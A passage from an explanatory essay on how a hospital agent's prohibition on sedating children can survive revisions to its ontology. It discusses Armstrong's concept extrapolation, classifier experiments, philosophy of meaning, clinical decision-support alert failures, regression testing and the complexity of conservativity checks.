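The condition most likely to fail is agreement on observables, because people often revise a model when its predictions turn out to be wrong. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the old model predicts that three moves to the right take the agent from the left end to the right end, while the new model predicts that they leave it one square short. The models therefore predict different observations after the third move, and the theorem does not apply to those observations. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about other things, provided they agree on the chosen X₁ and X₂. A hospital that corrects its model of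 how drugs interact may still predict the same barcode reports and test results, and those would be enough to translate Sedative. But if it discovers that many of its vials have the wrong label, the old and new models will differ on how often the barcode reader and the test match.

In other cases there is no suitable latent. Suppose the hospital forbids a treatment for patients who have refused it, and the only trace of a refusal is a note by one nurse. No other observation reveals the refusal, so the concept is not redundant. A new schema could omit refusals and still fully explain how the other records relate to one another, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the prohibition can be translated. Concepts can also fail partially, when they still sort most cases but give no clear answer for some new ones. AI safety researchers call this model splintering. Translating the prohibition then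 requires deciding whether it applies to those new cases.

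## Fourth view: people must decide how a prohibition extends to new cases

On the fourth view, a prohibition's old wording and past cases sometimes leave open whether it covers a new case. No further logic or data can settle the question, so somebody has to choose. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this view with Rebecca Gorman and others. He expects that AI systems will eventually have to make such choices themselves, as people would, but for current systems he leaves the choices to people.

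### Concepts as bundles of features

Model splintering, as Armstrong and Gorman define it, occurs when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. If this makes a goal, reward or preference invalid, they call it value splintering. Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from one model to the other. When it becomes unclear what a prohibition forbids, that is a case of value splintering.

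Concepts break down in this way because most are collections of features that usually go together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives death as an example. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, so it made no difference which of these the definition mentioned. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally define death as brain death, and would have to change the definition again if they learned to repair brains.

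Some concepts have only one plausible successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that relativity left little choice about how to extend the Newtonian concept of inertial mass. But the everyday concept of temperature has two successors: the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold.

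### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong describes a model as a triple M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as a drug's class or a patient's age. E is the set of environments, the situations the model is meant to cover, described by their features. Q gives the probability of some features given others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law.

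A model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) refines M if it covers at least the same situations and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. Let E₀\* be the part of E\* that M could already describe, and let q be the map from each situation in E₀\* to its old description, which leaves out the new details. For example, a more accurate gas law accounts for the size of the molecules, so it distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen, and q maps both to "a litre of gas".

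Let R be the old prohibition, with R(e) = 1 if it forbids the act in situation e and 0 if not. A candidate successor is any rule R\* that gives the same answers in the old situations:

```
R*(e) = R(q(e))   for every e in E₀*
```

The equation leaves the rest of E\* open, so many candidates always satisfy it. Some are absurd, such as a rule that makes an exception for one particular vial. Armstrong therefore considers only natural candidates, which roughly means simple ones, and says that R splinters if these differ noticeably. Unlike de Blanc's map, this method does not have to settle on one translation. But Armstrong has no exact definition of "natural", and he told AXRP that the formalism may be useful only as an aid to thinking.

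### A drug that sedates some children

Suppose the hospital buys a new drug for travel sickness that sedates some children and leaves others alert, depending on a liver enzyme. A blood test shows which children are susceptible. As far as the hospital knows, each of its old drugs sedated either every child or none, so nobody had to decide whether "sedative" means a drug that sedates children in general or one that sedates the child who takes it. Armstrong's approach leads to the following procedure.

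1. **Detect the break.** In the old records, a drug that sedated one child sedated them all. The new drug does not fit this pattern.
2. **List the candidates.** A sedative could be a drug that sedates every child, at least one child, or the child who is about to take it.
3. **Act only where all the candidates agree.** The agent gives a drug only if no candidate forbids it.
4. **Ask where they differ.** A person chooses, and a curator adds the answer to the schema.

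| Act | Sedates every child | Sedates at least one child | Sedates this child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midazolam for any child | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| New drug for a susceptible child | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| New drug for any other child | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Each candidate corresponds to a different addition to T0:

```
All three:                 TravelDrug ⊑ Drug
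                           Susceptible ⊑ Child

Sedates every child:       nothing more
Sedates at least one:      TravelDrug ⊑ Sedative
Sedates this child:        Administer ⊓ ∃drug.TravelDrug ⊓ ∃to.Susceptible ⊑ Forbidden
```

All three additions are conservative extensions of T0, because any model of T0 becomes a model of each if the two new concepts have no members. All three also pass the locality test. The formal checks of the first two views therefore can't distinguish between them. If nobody chooses, the first candidate takes effect by default, since a curator who only lists the new drug under Drug leaves the agent free to give it to every child.

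Under the procedure, by contrast, the agent withholds the new drug from all children until somebody answers. If the hospital then decides that only the effect on the particular child matters, the agent can treat children who are not susceptible. The hospital would also need the control program to require a blood test, because the records do not imply that an untested child is susceptible.

The procedure depends on which candidates the agent lists. If the agent had thought only of drugs that sedate every child, it would have found no disagreement and given the drug without asking. Armstrong told AXRP that getting the right candidate onto the list is probably harder than choosing it afterwards, and that people wrongly take "ask the human" to be the aim of his work, when he regards it as a stopgap.

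### The diamond-maker and carbon-13

Armstrong argues that the very simple agents researchers often use to study changes of concepts are misleading. His example is a diamond-making agent whose designers trained it only with ordinary carbon, carbon-12. It learned that carbon-12 diamond is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. When it then comes across carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon, it could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like another element. Both policies fit everything it has learned.

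Armstrong concludes that there is no answer to what this agent should do. Any method that produces one has added an assumption. The example leaves out the information that people use to solve harder problems, although it looks like an easy first step towards them. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, the buyers' wishes can settle whether carbon-13 is acceptable. If the agent also values beauty, carbon-13 may be as good as carbon-12, whereas an obsession with purity would count against carbon-13. The agent's designers may also have views on how its goals should change.

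T0 gives as little detail as the diamond-maker example, because it contains the prohibition but not the reason for it. If the hospital forbade sedatives because a sleeping child may stop breathing unnoticed, the new drug's effect on the particular child matters. If the hospital forbade them because nurses have no time to check each child's test results, it should probably forbid the new drug for all children. Writing the reason beside the prohibition would take little effort and would help whoever has to answer the agent's question.

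### Experiments with pictures and games

Researchers have tested parts of the procedure on image classifiers. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a set of pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. If the word and the expression always match in training, a classifier can learn to rely on either one. When it meets a smiling face marked "SAD", it should produce both readings and refer the choice to a person. DivDis, a similar method that Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, learns several classifiers that fit the training data and then uses a few new labels to choose one.

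Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two classifiers together. Both must fit the labelled pictures. The program then looks through new, unlabelled pictures for those on which the two are most likely to disagree, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. Let ℓ(y | x, θ) be the penalty on classifier θ for giving label y a low probability on picture x. Training reduces the sum of these penalties, averaged over each group of pictures:

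```
Labelled pictures:           ℓ(y | x, θ₁) + ℓ(y | x, θ₂)
Top k for "0 against 1":     ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)
Top k for "1 against 0":     ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)
```

The researchers chose k by guessing the minimum share of new pictures on which the two concepts differ. Across six image and text datasets, a guess of 10% gave the best results of any method when the true share was 10%. A guess of 50% was best when the true share was at least 50%, but did poorly when it was lower. A hospital would rarely know this share in advance. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that DivDis and similar methods are also highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

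One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird usually matches the background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the bird and about the background when the training labels described only the bird. The last column is for the combination of bird and background on which the method did worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
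| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT (an earlier method) | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, guess of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, guess of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE with the higher guess recovered both concepts well without any labels for the backgrounds. But it misclassified 29% of the examples in the worst combination, and reliable answers matter most for a prohibition when the combination is unusual. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case a person would choose neither of the two candidates on the list.

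Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested the later steps in CoinRun, a platform game. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so ordinary agents learn to run right and ignore the coin when it is elsewhere. An agent that pursued both possible goals beat a baseline of random moves and jumps to the right by twice the ordinary agent's margin. An agent that asked one question about which goal was correct beat the baseline by more than four times that margin.

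These picture tests are still very different from a hospital's rules. Armstrong (2026) also cautions, in the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, that a large image model could pass them just because it has already seen enough unusual cases, without learning anything about how to extend a concept.

### How often the agent must ask

Something about the world is always new. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, pointed out that almost every day the record of Bitcoin transactions is longer than ever before. A rule that forbids sedatives until the record reaches some greater length, and allows them afterwards, fits all the old cases. An agent that treated such rules as possible interpretations of the prohibition would have to ask about every dose.

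Armstrong accepts that models splinter constantly, but expects few of the possible extensions of a rule to be reasonable. He would discard extensions that reverse themselves for no apparent reason, because people's values do not behave like that and people do not want them to. This is sensible, but he had no program that could do it, and the filter is risky for prohibitions. If it discards a strange-looking extension that was correct, the agent acts without asking.

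Even reasonable candidates can be numerous. Suppose n features always occurred together in the old cases. Those cases settle only two of the 2ⁿ combinations, the one with all the features and the one with none, so the number of possible rules is:

```
2^(2ⁿ − 2)
```

That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and over a billion for five. Nobody could review a billion rules, but the agent can ask about each combination of features when it first occurs. Five features leave at most 30 combinations to ask about, and each answer also covers later cases with the same combination, unless another feature turns out to matter.

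An agent that cannot ask people could look for a compromise between the candidates. One option Armstrong suggested is to add the logarithms of the utilities that the candidates assign to an outcome. An outcome with utilities of 100 and 0.01 scores ln 1 = 0, while one with utilities of 2 and 2 scores ln 4 ≈ 1.4, so the agent prefers the second even though the first has a much higher average. Filan objected that no compromise is possible if one candidate is the exact reverse of another. Armstrong agreed that the method works badly with directly opposed values and called it a placeholder. The hospital agent can still refuse to act, but a child may then go without a drug.

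### Whether people can judge the new cases

An agent whose concepts differ from ours must describe a case before people can judge it. The first part of *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) notes that a list of the future positions of atoms could be accurate and still mean nothing to us. The agent must summarise, and to choose what to include, it must already judge what matters. A nurse might approve "a travel-sickness drug for Anna" but not "a drug that will put Anna to sleep on the coach", even if both describe the same dose.

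In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong tests how much the description matters. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong described the chicken to the language model Claude as a listener's "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid and had been grabbed by the neck. Claude noticed the similarity to the story but still concluded that the fellow was human. Armstrong admits that the wording was deliberately misleading.

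One reader objected that people who see a chicken receive far more information than a model that reads a few words about it. This criticism of the comparison is fair and suggests a partial remedy. The agent should show the nurse the test results and observations behind its summary, in terms the nurse already uses. That will not help if the evidence makes sense only in the agent's concepts. Armstrong thinks the agent would then need to extend the idea of an informed answer to the new situation, which is the same kind of problem that asking the nurse was supposed to solve.

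### Old values or new ones under an old name

Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He thinks the second follows fairly directly from the first, although the original writers did not intend it. Most people today would agree that the change was good, but they judge it by present-day values, and a society that had extended the claim differently might be just as pleased with its own version. Armstrong concedes on AXRP that what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgement, which also has to be extended.

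Science offers limited help here. Armstrong points out that scientists could abandon vitalism when it stopped being useful, but an agent whose goal is to avoid human suffering cannot abandon the concept of suffering. It needs a new concept to replace the old one, and no observation can prove that the replacement is wrong.

A series of small revisions can also conceal a choice. Suppose the hospital's old drugs that made children sleepy were exactly the ones that slowed their breathing. New drugs then arrive, but the schema records only whether they cause sleepiness, so the prohibition becomes a ban on drugs that make children sleepy. Later, the hospital starts recording effects on breathing too. Because the prohibition already refers to sleepiness, nobody has to decide again what it covers. If the hospital had gone straight from the old cases to the final schema, it would have had to decide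 whether sleepiness or slow breathing was the reason for the rule.

For this reason, Armstrong recommends comparing each new model with the original cases rather than with the previous version. The hospital can do this only if it keeps the original cases, including details its schema did not record at the time.

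## Do the same consequences amount to the same meaning?

Conservativity checks and locked modules both protect a schema's logical consequences. A hospital that relies on them assumes that a prohibition with the same consequences still has the same meaning. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and how to judge R4 depends on whether it is true. R4 passed both tests but left the agent free to sedate new child patients.

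### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Inferentialists hold that the meaning of a word is its role in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example that understanding "brother" means being prepared to infer that a male sibling is a brother and that a brother has parents. On this account, the meaning of Sedative in T0 consists of what makes something a sedative (being midazolam) and what follows if it is one (that it is a drug, and that the agent may not give it to a child). The meaning therefore stays the same if those inferences do.

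Arthur Prior attacked this idea in 1960. If rules of inference were enough to give a word a meaning, anyone could create a meaningful word by writing down some rules. Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two:

```
From A, infer A tonk B.
From A tonk B, infer B.
```

Tonk's first rule leads from "Anna is a child" to "Anna is a child tonk Anna is a giraffe", and the second leads from there to "Anna is a giraffe". Any statement therefore follows from any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* traces the problem to tonk's combination of the rule for introducing "or" with the rule for eliminating "and". Prior concluded that a word must have a meaning before anyone can tell which inferences with it are valid.

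Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that Prior had shown only that new words need a condition. The book *Relevant Logic* explains that Belnap compared a new word to a definition, which cannot bring things into existence. The rules for the word may allow new inferences that contain it, but no new inferences that use only old words. Tonk fails because it allows the inference from A to B, which does not contain "tonk". Belnap's condition is that the new rules form a conservative extension, and Ghilardi and colleagues ask the same of a schema.

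A schema can contain something very like tonk. The pharmacist's two earlier statements, Antihistamine ⊑ CausesDrowsiness and CausesDrowsiness ⊑ Sedative, together make every antihistamine a sedative. The first specifies what belongs to the new class, CausesDrowsiness, and the second specifies what follows from belonging to it, but the two do not match.

*Relevant Logic* objects that Belnap's condition can exclude perfectly good words. Take the usual rules for "and", "or" and "if", and then add the classical rules for "not". It is now possible to prove Peirce's law, which was not provable before:

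```
((A → B) → A) → A
```

The law does not contain "not", so the extension is not conservative, but hardly anyone thinks "not" is as defective as tonk. The book adds that this rejection may be too quick, because the same rules for "not" are conservative in the setting where Belnap presented them. Either way, Belnap assumed that the old rules settled every valid inference in the old words. That may be reasonable for a finished system of logic, but not for a drug list, whose curators keep learning new facts about old drugs.

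The condition does help inferentialists with another problem. If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, then any change of belief changes that meaning, and it is hard to see how a word could keep its meaning over time. Even R1 would change the meaning of Child, because it adds an inference from Teenager to Child. An inferentialist who counts only inferences among the old names can say that R1 does not change the meaning of Child.

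### The permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that inferences cannot determine what words refer to. *New Philosophy for a New Millennium* notes that the version in his *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is called the permutation argument. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, gives a simplified illustration with three words and five things. A hospital version also needs only five things: Anna, a vial of midazolam, a vial of an antihistamine, and the two possible acts of giving her one vial or the other.

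Start with the intended interpretation of T0. Then exchange the two vials, and also the two acts, wherever they occur.

| Name in T0 | Intended interpretation | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Child, Patient | Anna | Anna |
| Administer | Both acts | Both acts |
| *to* | Links both acts to Anna | Links both acts to Anna |
| *drug* | Links each act to the vial it uses | Links each act to the vial it uses |
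| Drug | Both vials | Both vials |
| Analgesic | Nothing | Nothing |
| Midazolam, Sedative | The midazolam | The antihistamine |
| Antihistamine | The antihistamine | The midazolam |
| Forbidden | Giving Anna the midazolam | Giving Anna the antihistamine |

All six statements of T0 are true in both columns. In the last column, everything in Midazolam is still in Sedative, and the only act that gives a child something in Sedative is still in Forbidden. But that act now involves the antihistamine, and nothing forbids giving Anna the midazolam.

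The same thing happens with any schema and any rearrangement. Let π be the rearrangement, which sends each thing to the one that takes its place. Let I(X) be what the name X stands for at first, and J(X) what it stands for afterwards:

```
For every name X:            J(X) = π(I(X))
So for every concept C:      J(C) = π(I(C))
So for all C and D:          I(C) ⊆ I(D)   if and only if   J(C) ⊆ J(D)
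```

The second line holds because the rearrangement moves the members of a concept together with everything they are linked to. If an act involves a sedative, whatever replaces the act involves whatever replaces the sedative. The same reasoning works for ⊓, ⊔, ¬ and number restrictions. The third line then follows, so exactly the same statements are true before and after the rearrangement.

Adding statements to the schema does not help, because the rearrangement keeps them true as well. The hospital might add that everything with barcode 123 is midazolam, but the rearrangement also changes what "barcode 123" refers to. Azzouni argues more generally that fixed sentences containing the terms can do little by themselves to determine what the terms refer to.

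Putnam was challenging the philosophical theory of metaphysical realism. As Khlentzos (2025) presents the challenge in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, a realist who calls one interpretation the intended one must explain what makes it so when another fits every observation and theoretical requirement just as well. A hospital does not have to answer this in general, because the barcode reader itself connects Midazolam to the right vials, not a statement about the reader.

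But that connection can break. Suppose the supplier swaps the two drugs' barcodes and nobody updates the reader. The agent scans a vial of midazolam, records it as an antihistamine and gives it to Anna. The schema hasn't changed, so a test that compares the old schema's consequences with the new one's would find no difference. No test on entailments alone can detect a change of grounding, however powerful its logic.

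### Rules for entering facts

Inferentialists can reply that this picture of how people use words is too narrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the theory. The "short-armed" version counts only the steps from one sentence to another, while the "long-armed" version also counts the steps from perception to sentences and from sentences to action, which the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called language-entry and language-departure moves.

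In the hospital, the agent makes an entry move when it scans a vial and records Midazolam(vial7), and a departure move when it derives Forbidden(dose1) and refuses to give the dose. Swapping the barcodes changes the entry move. A long-armed inferentialist can therefore agree with Putnam's side that the predicate Midazolam no longer works as it did, even though all its consequences within the schema are the same.

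Entry moves are not enough on their own either. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but nobody thinks it understands the concept of temperature. According to the encyclopedia, to grasp the concept red, a person must also know, for example, that red things are coloured and not blue. Similarly, after R2, the barcode reader still recognises every vial of midazolam, but this no longer protects any child, because the schema has lost the step from midazolam to sedatives.

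A more important dispute for prohibitions is whether meaning depends on how people actually use a term or on how they ought to use it. After R4, the clerks stop recording new children as Child. If their habits determine the meaning, Child has come to mean something like "child admitted before the change", and the prohibition still covers everyone it refers to. If correct use determines the meaning, Tom, the new six-year-old, is a child whatever the clerks enter, and the prohibition has failed to protect him. A safety check needs the second reading, because if the clerks' habits defined correct use, leaving Tom out could not count as a mistake.

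### The verdict on R4

R4 adds two statements to T0, Infant ⊑ Patient and Minor ⊑ Patient, and the result is a conservative extension. Any model of T0 can be made a model of the new schema by giving Infant and Minor no members, so R4 passes even the model version of the check. It also passes the locality test.

Suppose the agent plans to give Tom the midazolam in vial7. It records Administer(dose2), drug(dose2, vial7), Midazolam(vial7), to(dose2, tom) and Minor(tom). These facts and the new schema are true in a situation where Tom is a patient and a minor but not a child, and where Forbidden is empty. Forbidden(dose2) therefore does not follow, and the agent gives Tom the dose. It will do the same for every patient the desk records as a minor.

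One more statement repairs the schema:

```
Infant ⊔ Minor ⊑ Child
```

This combines the two bridge axioms from the third view, so dose2 is now forbidden. But the repaired schema is a conservative extension of T0, again because the statement is true if there are no infants or minors. A schema with the opposite statement, Infant ⊔ Minor ⊑ ¬Child, is also a conservative extension of T0 for this reason, and it permanently excludes Tom from the prohibition.

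| Schema | Conservative extension of T0? | Passes the locality test? | Is midazolam for Tom forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R4 and Infant ⊔ Minor ⊑ Child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R4 and Infant ⊔ Minor ⊑ ¬Child | Yes | Yes | No |

The three schemas have the same consequences in the old vocabulary, so no comparison restricted to that vocabulary can distinguish the repaired schema from the other two.

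Adding Infant and Minor to the protected vocabulary makes the result worse. The condition from the first view requires the old and new schemas to forbid the same acts, whatever the records contain. T0 has no statements about minors, so it does not forbid giving midazolam to someone recorded only as a minor. R4 does not forbid it either, so it passes. The repaired schema does forbid it, so it fails. The check is designed to detect change, but once the desk uses different words, the prohibition has to change to protect the same children.

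### Drug codes that the rules did not recognise

The thyroid alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed in the same way. After another system changed amiodarone's code, new patients got a code that was not in the alert, just as Tom gets a label that is not in the prohibition. By the time of the failed demonstration, the alert had failed to fire an estimated 9,774 times, or 29% of the expected number. Wright and colleagues note that the number of patients affected was probably smaller, because the alert can fire several times for one patient. The fix took a day and added the new code to the rule, much as a bridge axiom would.

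Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American hospitals and health systems. New codes or terms that nobody had added to the rules were the third most common cause, after mistakes in building rules and in designing them. One case almost exactly matches R4. A medical centre had an alert for patients who had taken carbamazepine for at least a year without a blood test of its level. When regulators approved a new brand, Equetro, staff added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could order it but didn't add it to the alert, so doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminder.

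New codes can also make an alert fire too often. If the laboratory changes the code for a test, an alert that recommends the test may keep firing after the patient has had it, because the rule does not recognise the result.

Comparing consequences could have detected another kind of fault at Brigham and Women's. An alert recommended lead tests for two-year-olds, and somebody apparently added conditions on sex and smoking to it by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so both were always false and the alert could never fire. It failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times in 850 days. In a description logic, this would be like adding a condition with no members to the left-hand side of a prohibition. The prohibition would then lose its consequences, and the first view's check would detect the loss, although it would have passed the change to amiodarone's code.

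Hospitals seldom find such faults through checks. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 medical information officers, of whom 24 said that users had reported malfunctions, 9 had found some through testing, and 6 had found some by reviewing how their alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not confident at all. Users are also less likely to report an alert that fails to fire, which lets a forbidden act through, than one that fires wrongly.

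### Coverage axioms

A hospital can do better with checks that include the way facts enter the schema. The cheapest uses coverage axioms, which state that certain concepts together include every case. The hospital could add a concept Adult and two statements:

```
Adult ⊓ Child ⊑ ⊥
Patient ⊑ Child ⊔ Adult
```

Every patient is then either a child or an adult, and nobody is both. These statements give the hospital a test for each label on the admissions form, though they do not make Tom a child. For every label X, the schema must entail either X ⊑ Child or X ⊑ Adult. Under R4 it entails neither for Minor, so the revision fails before the desk records any patients, whereas the repaired schema passes.

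The labels have to come from the form. If the desk starts using a word that nobody has added to the schema, a test that takes its labels from the schema will miss it.

The control program can apply the same idea to each patient by refusing to give a drug unless the records show whether the patient is a child or an adult. This rule would have stopped Tom's dose and the dose for Ben, whose age nobody had recorded. It is much less restrictive than requiring proof that every act is permitted.

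But a schema can cover every label and still classify some of them wrongly. If a curator adds Infant ⊔ Minor ⊑ ¬Child, the schema entails that every minor is an adult. Every label now counts as either child or adult, so the test passes, and the agent sedates Tom.

### Replayed cases

To detect a wrong classification, the hospital needs cases with known answers. Clinicians can label midazolam for a six-year-old as "refuse" and an antihistamine for a six-year-old as "allow", for example, and a program can replay the labeled cases after each revision. Software engineers call this regression testing. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both old and new rules this way, in the live system, after any change related to the alerts. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's builder do the testing. Old rules need testing because an editor can change one by mistake while meaning to change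 another, as may have happened with the lead alert, and nobody would then think to test the rule that was actually changed.

A replayed case must start from the raw information and pass through the same steps as a real one. If the hospital had saved its test case as Child(anna), the agent would refuse the dose under R4 and the test would pass. If it had instead saved a date of birth and admitted the patient through the desk's current software, the software would record a minor, the agent would give the dose and the test would fail. The thyroid alert shows the same danger, since a test patient created before the code changed would have triggered it correctly for years.

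For the barcodes, the check has to start even earlier than a saved scan, with somebody scanning a vial whose contents they know.

Hospitals already test their ordering systems on set cases. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that surveys hospitals, evaluates whether these systems flag dangerous drug orders. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (2016), 64% of hospitals fully met Leapfrog's standard in 2015, but the systems failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones. Such tests can find many problems, but only in situations that somebody thought to include. The labels also depend on human judgement. The travel-sickness drug in the fourth view would have no agreed label until somebody decided what counts as a sedative.

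### Firing rates

Monitoring how often each rule fires does not require anyone to think of cases in advance. After finding the thyroid fault, Wright and colleagues graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts, and the lead alert immediately stood out. For each faulty alert, they fitted a simple model to the normal periods, allowing for the long-term trend and weekends, and compared its predictions with the actual numbers. More automatic methods also seem to work. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods on four decision-support systems, and all six found the known malfunctions. Finding an unknown fault is harder, because the people running the method must also decide which of its alarms to investigate.

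A drop in a rule's firing rate takes a long time to detect if the rule seldom fires. Suppose the prohibition on sedating children normally stops two doses a week, at random times. Even if it works perfectly, the chance of a week without any stops is e⁻², or about 14%, so one such week is weak evidence of a fault. Three in a row would justify an investigation, because the chance of that is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. But if R4 had caused the lack of stops, the agent would by then have given about six doses that it should have refused.

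A faster signal is the number of new records that use each concept in the prohibition. After R4, the number of new patients recorded as Child falls to zero on the first day, even though the prohibition still fires for children admitted earlier. The thyroid alert's firing rate did not change for a year after the alert failed, but the number of new amiodarone prescriptions under the old code would have dropped to zero immediately.

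## Can the checks be run on schemas of working size?

A check is useful only if a computer can finish it before the revised schema goes live. Researchers disagree about whether exact checks can meet that condition. In 2006, Ghilardi and colleagues were fairly hopeful, arguing that if an extension is small compared with the schema, an exact conservativity check is not much harder than the reasoning that existing programs already do. A year later two of them, Lutz and Wolter, wrote a more cautious paper with Dirk Walther. The three expected efficient tools to be difficult to build, and suggested using approximations or restricting what curators may write.

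### Worst cases

Both papers rely on proofs about how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the input size n, for the hardest possible inputs. Polynomial growth, such as n³, is usually manageable. Problems in the class ExpTime can take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, and those in 2ExpTime can take doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ). If n is 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. No program can solve an undecidable problem correctly in every case.

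The table combines results from Lutz and colleagues, Botoeva and colleagues and, for ALCO, Jung and colleagues.

| Language | Version of the check | Result | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic EL | Concept and query | Polynomial time | Feasible even for very large schemas |
| EL | Concept and query | ExpTime-complete | Much harder than ordinary entailment, which takes polynomial time in EL |
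| ALC | Concept | 2ExpTime-complete | One exponential harder than ordinary entailment |
| ALCQI (ALC with number restrictions and backward roles) | Concept | 2ExpTime-complete | The additions to ALC do not move the check into a harder class |
| ALCO (ALC with names for individual things) | Concept | 3ExpTime-hard | At least one exponential harder than for ALC |
| ALCQIO (all of these together) | Concept | Undecidable | No program always works, for this language or for OWL DL, which contains it |
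| ALC | Query, for database-style queries | Undecidable | No program always works |
| EL and ALC | Model | Undecidable | The strictest version fails even in the simplest language |

The hospital agent asks only whether a particular act is forbidden, but this restriction does not always make the check easier. Botoeva and colleagues report that the query version is undecidable even for questions about a single concept name if a schema in ALC can also declare that a role links each thing to at most one other thing. A hospital might well want such a declaration, for example that each dose goes to at most one patient.

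Other logics have similar limits. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (2017) shows that conservativity is undecidable in two parts of first-order logic, even though programs can decide in both whether a statement has a model. In the overlap of the two, conservativity is decidable in doubly exponential time. A related result concerns uniform interpolants, which are what remains after forgetting some names. *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a uniform interpolant exists in hybrid modal logics, which resemble ALC with names for individual things.

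### Why new names cost the most

Ghilardi and colleagues' optimism comes from measuring the old schema and the additions separately. Let |T| be the size of the old schema, |Δ| the size of the additions, and p a polynomial. If Σ contains all the old names, their algorithm for ALC takes at most this long:

```
2^( p(|T|) × 2^p(|Δ|) )
```

The algorithm's running time is singly exponential in the size of the old schema and doubly exponential in the size of the additions because of what it has to track. It looks for a situation that the old schema allows and the extended one rules out. A full description of a situation in the old vocabulary specifies which old concepts each thing belongs to, but not which new ones, so the algorithm has to keep a list for each thing of the combinations of new concepts it could still have. If any thing's list is empty, the extension rules out the situation, and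 the description is a witness.

Suppose there are ten independent old concepts and three new ones. A thing can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of old concepts. There are 2³ = 8 combinations of new concepts, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible lists of those combinations. Pairing each old combination with each list gives 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 cases. An eleventh old concept would double this number, but a fourth new concept would multiply it by 256.

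If a revision adds statements but no new names, as R3 does, the exact check is no harder than ordinary entailment. The same goes for additions in SecureGARD, whose vocabulary is fixed. OaK's revisions can introduce new entity types, so checking them can take much more computation.

Leaving old names out of Σ removes the advantage. The description then leaves some old concepts unsettled, so the algorithm needs lists for those too. Ghilardi and colleagues prove that the problem becomes doubly exponential in the size of the old schema, even if the only addition is a statement that one concept covers everything. In the worst case, a smaller Σ therefore makes the differences harder to find, although there are fewer of them to read.

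### Witnesses that are too long to read

Even when a check finishes, the witness may be too long for anyone to read. The length of the shortest witness can be doubly exponential in the size of the schemas in EL, and triply exponential in ALC.

The cause is similar to that of very long uniform interpolants. The additions can use new names as a binary counter with n digits. A witness contains only old names, so it has to describe explicitly every branch of a structure 2ⁿ steps deep. If each step has two branches, the structure has 2^(2ⁿ) tips, which is more than four billion when n is 5.

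In ALC, the schemas can encode a much longer counter. Ghilardi and colleagues construct extensions whose shortest witnesses have at least this length:

```
2^( 2ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 )
```

For n = 2 this is about nine quintillion symbols, although the schemas grow only in proportion to n². These schemas were constructed to prove a theorem, and nothing in the hospital's drug list resembles them.

### Three ways to compare versions

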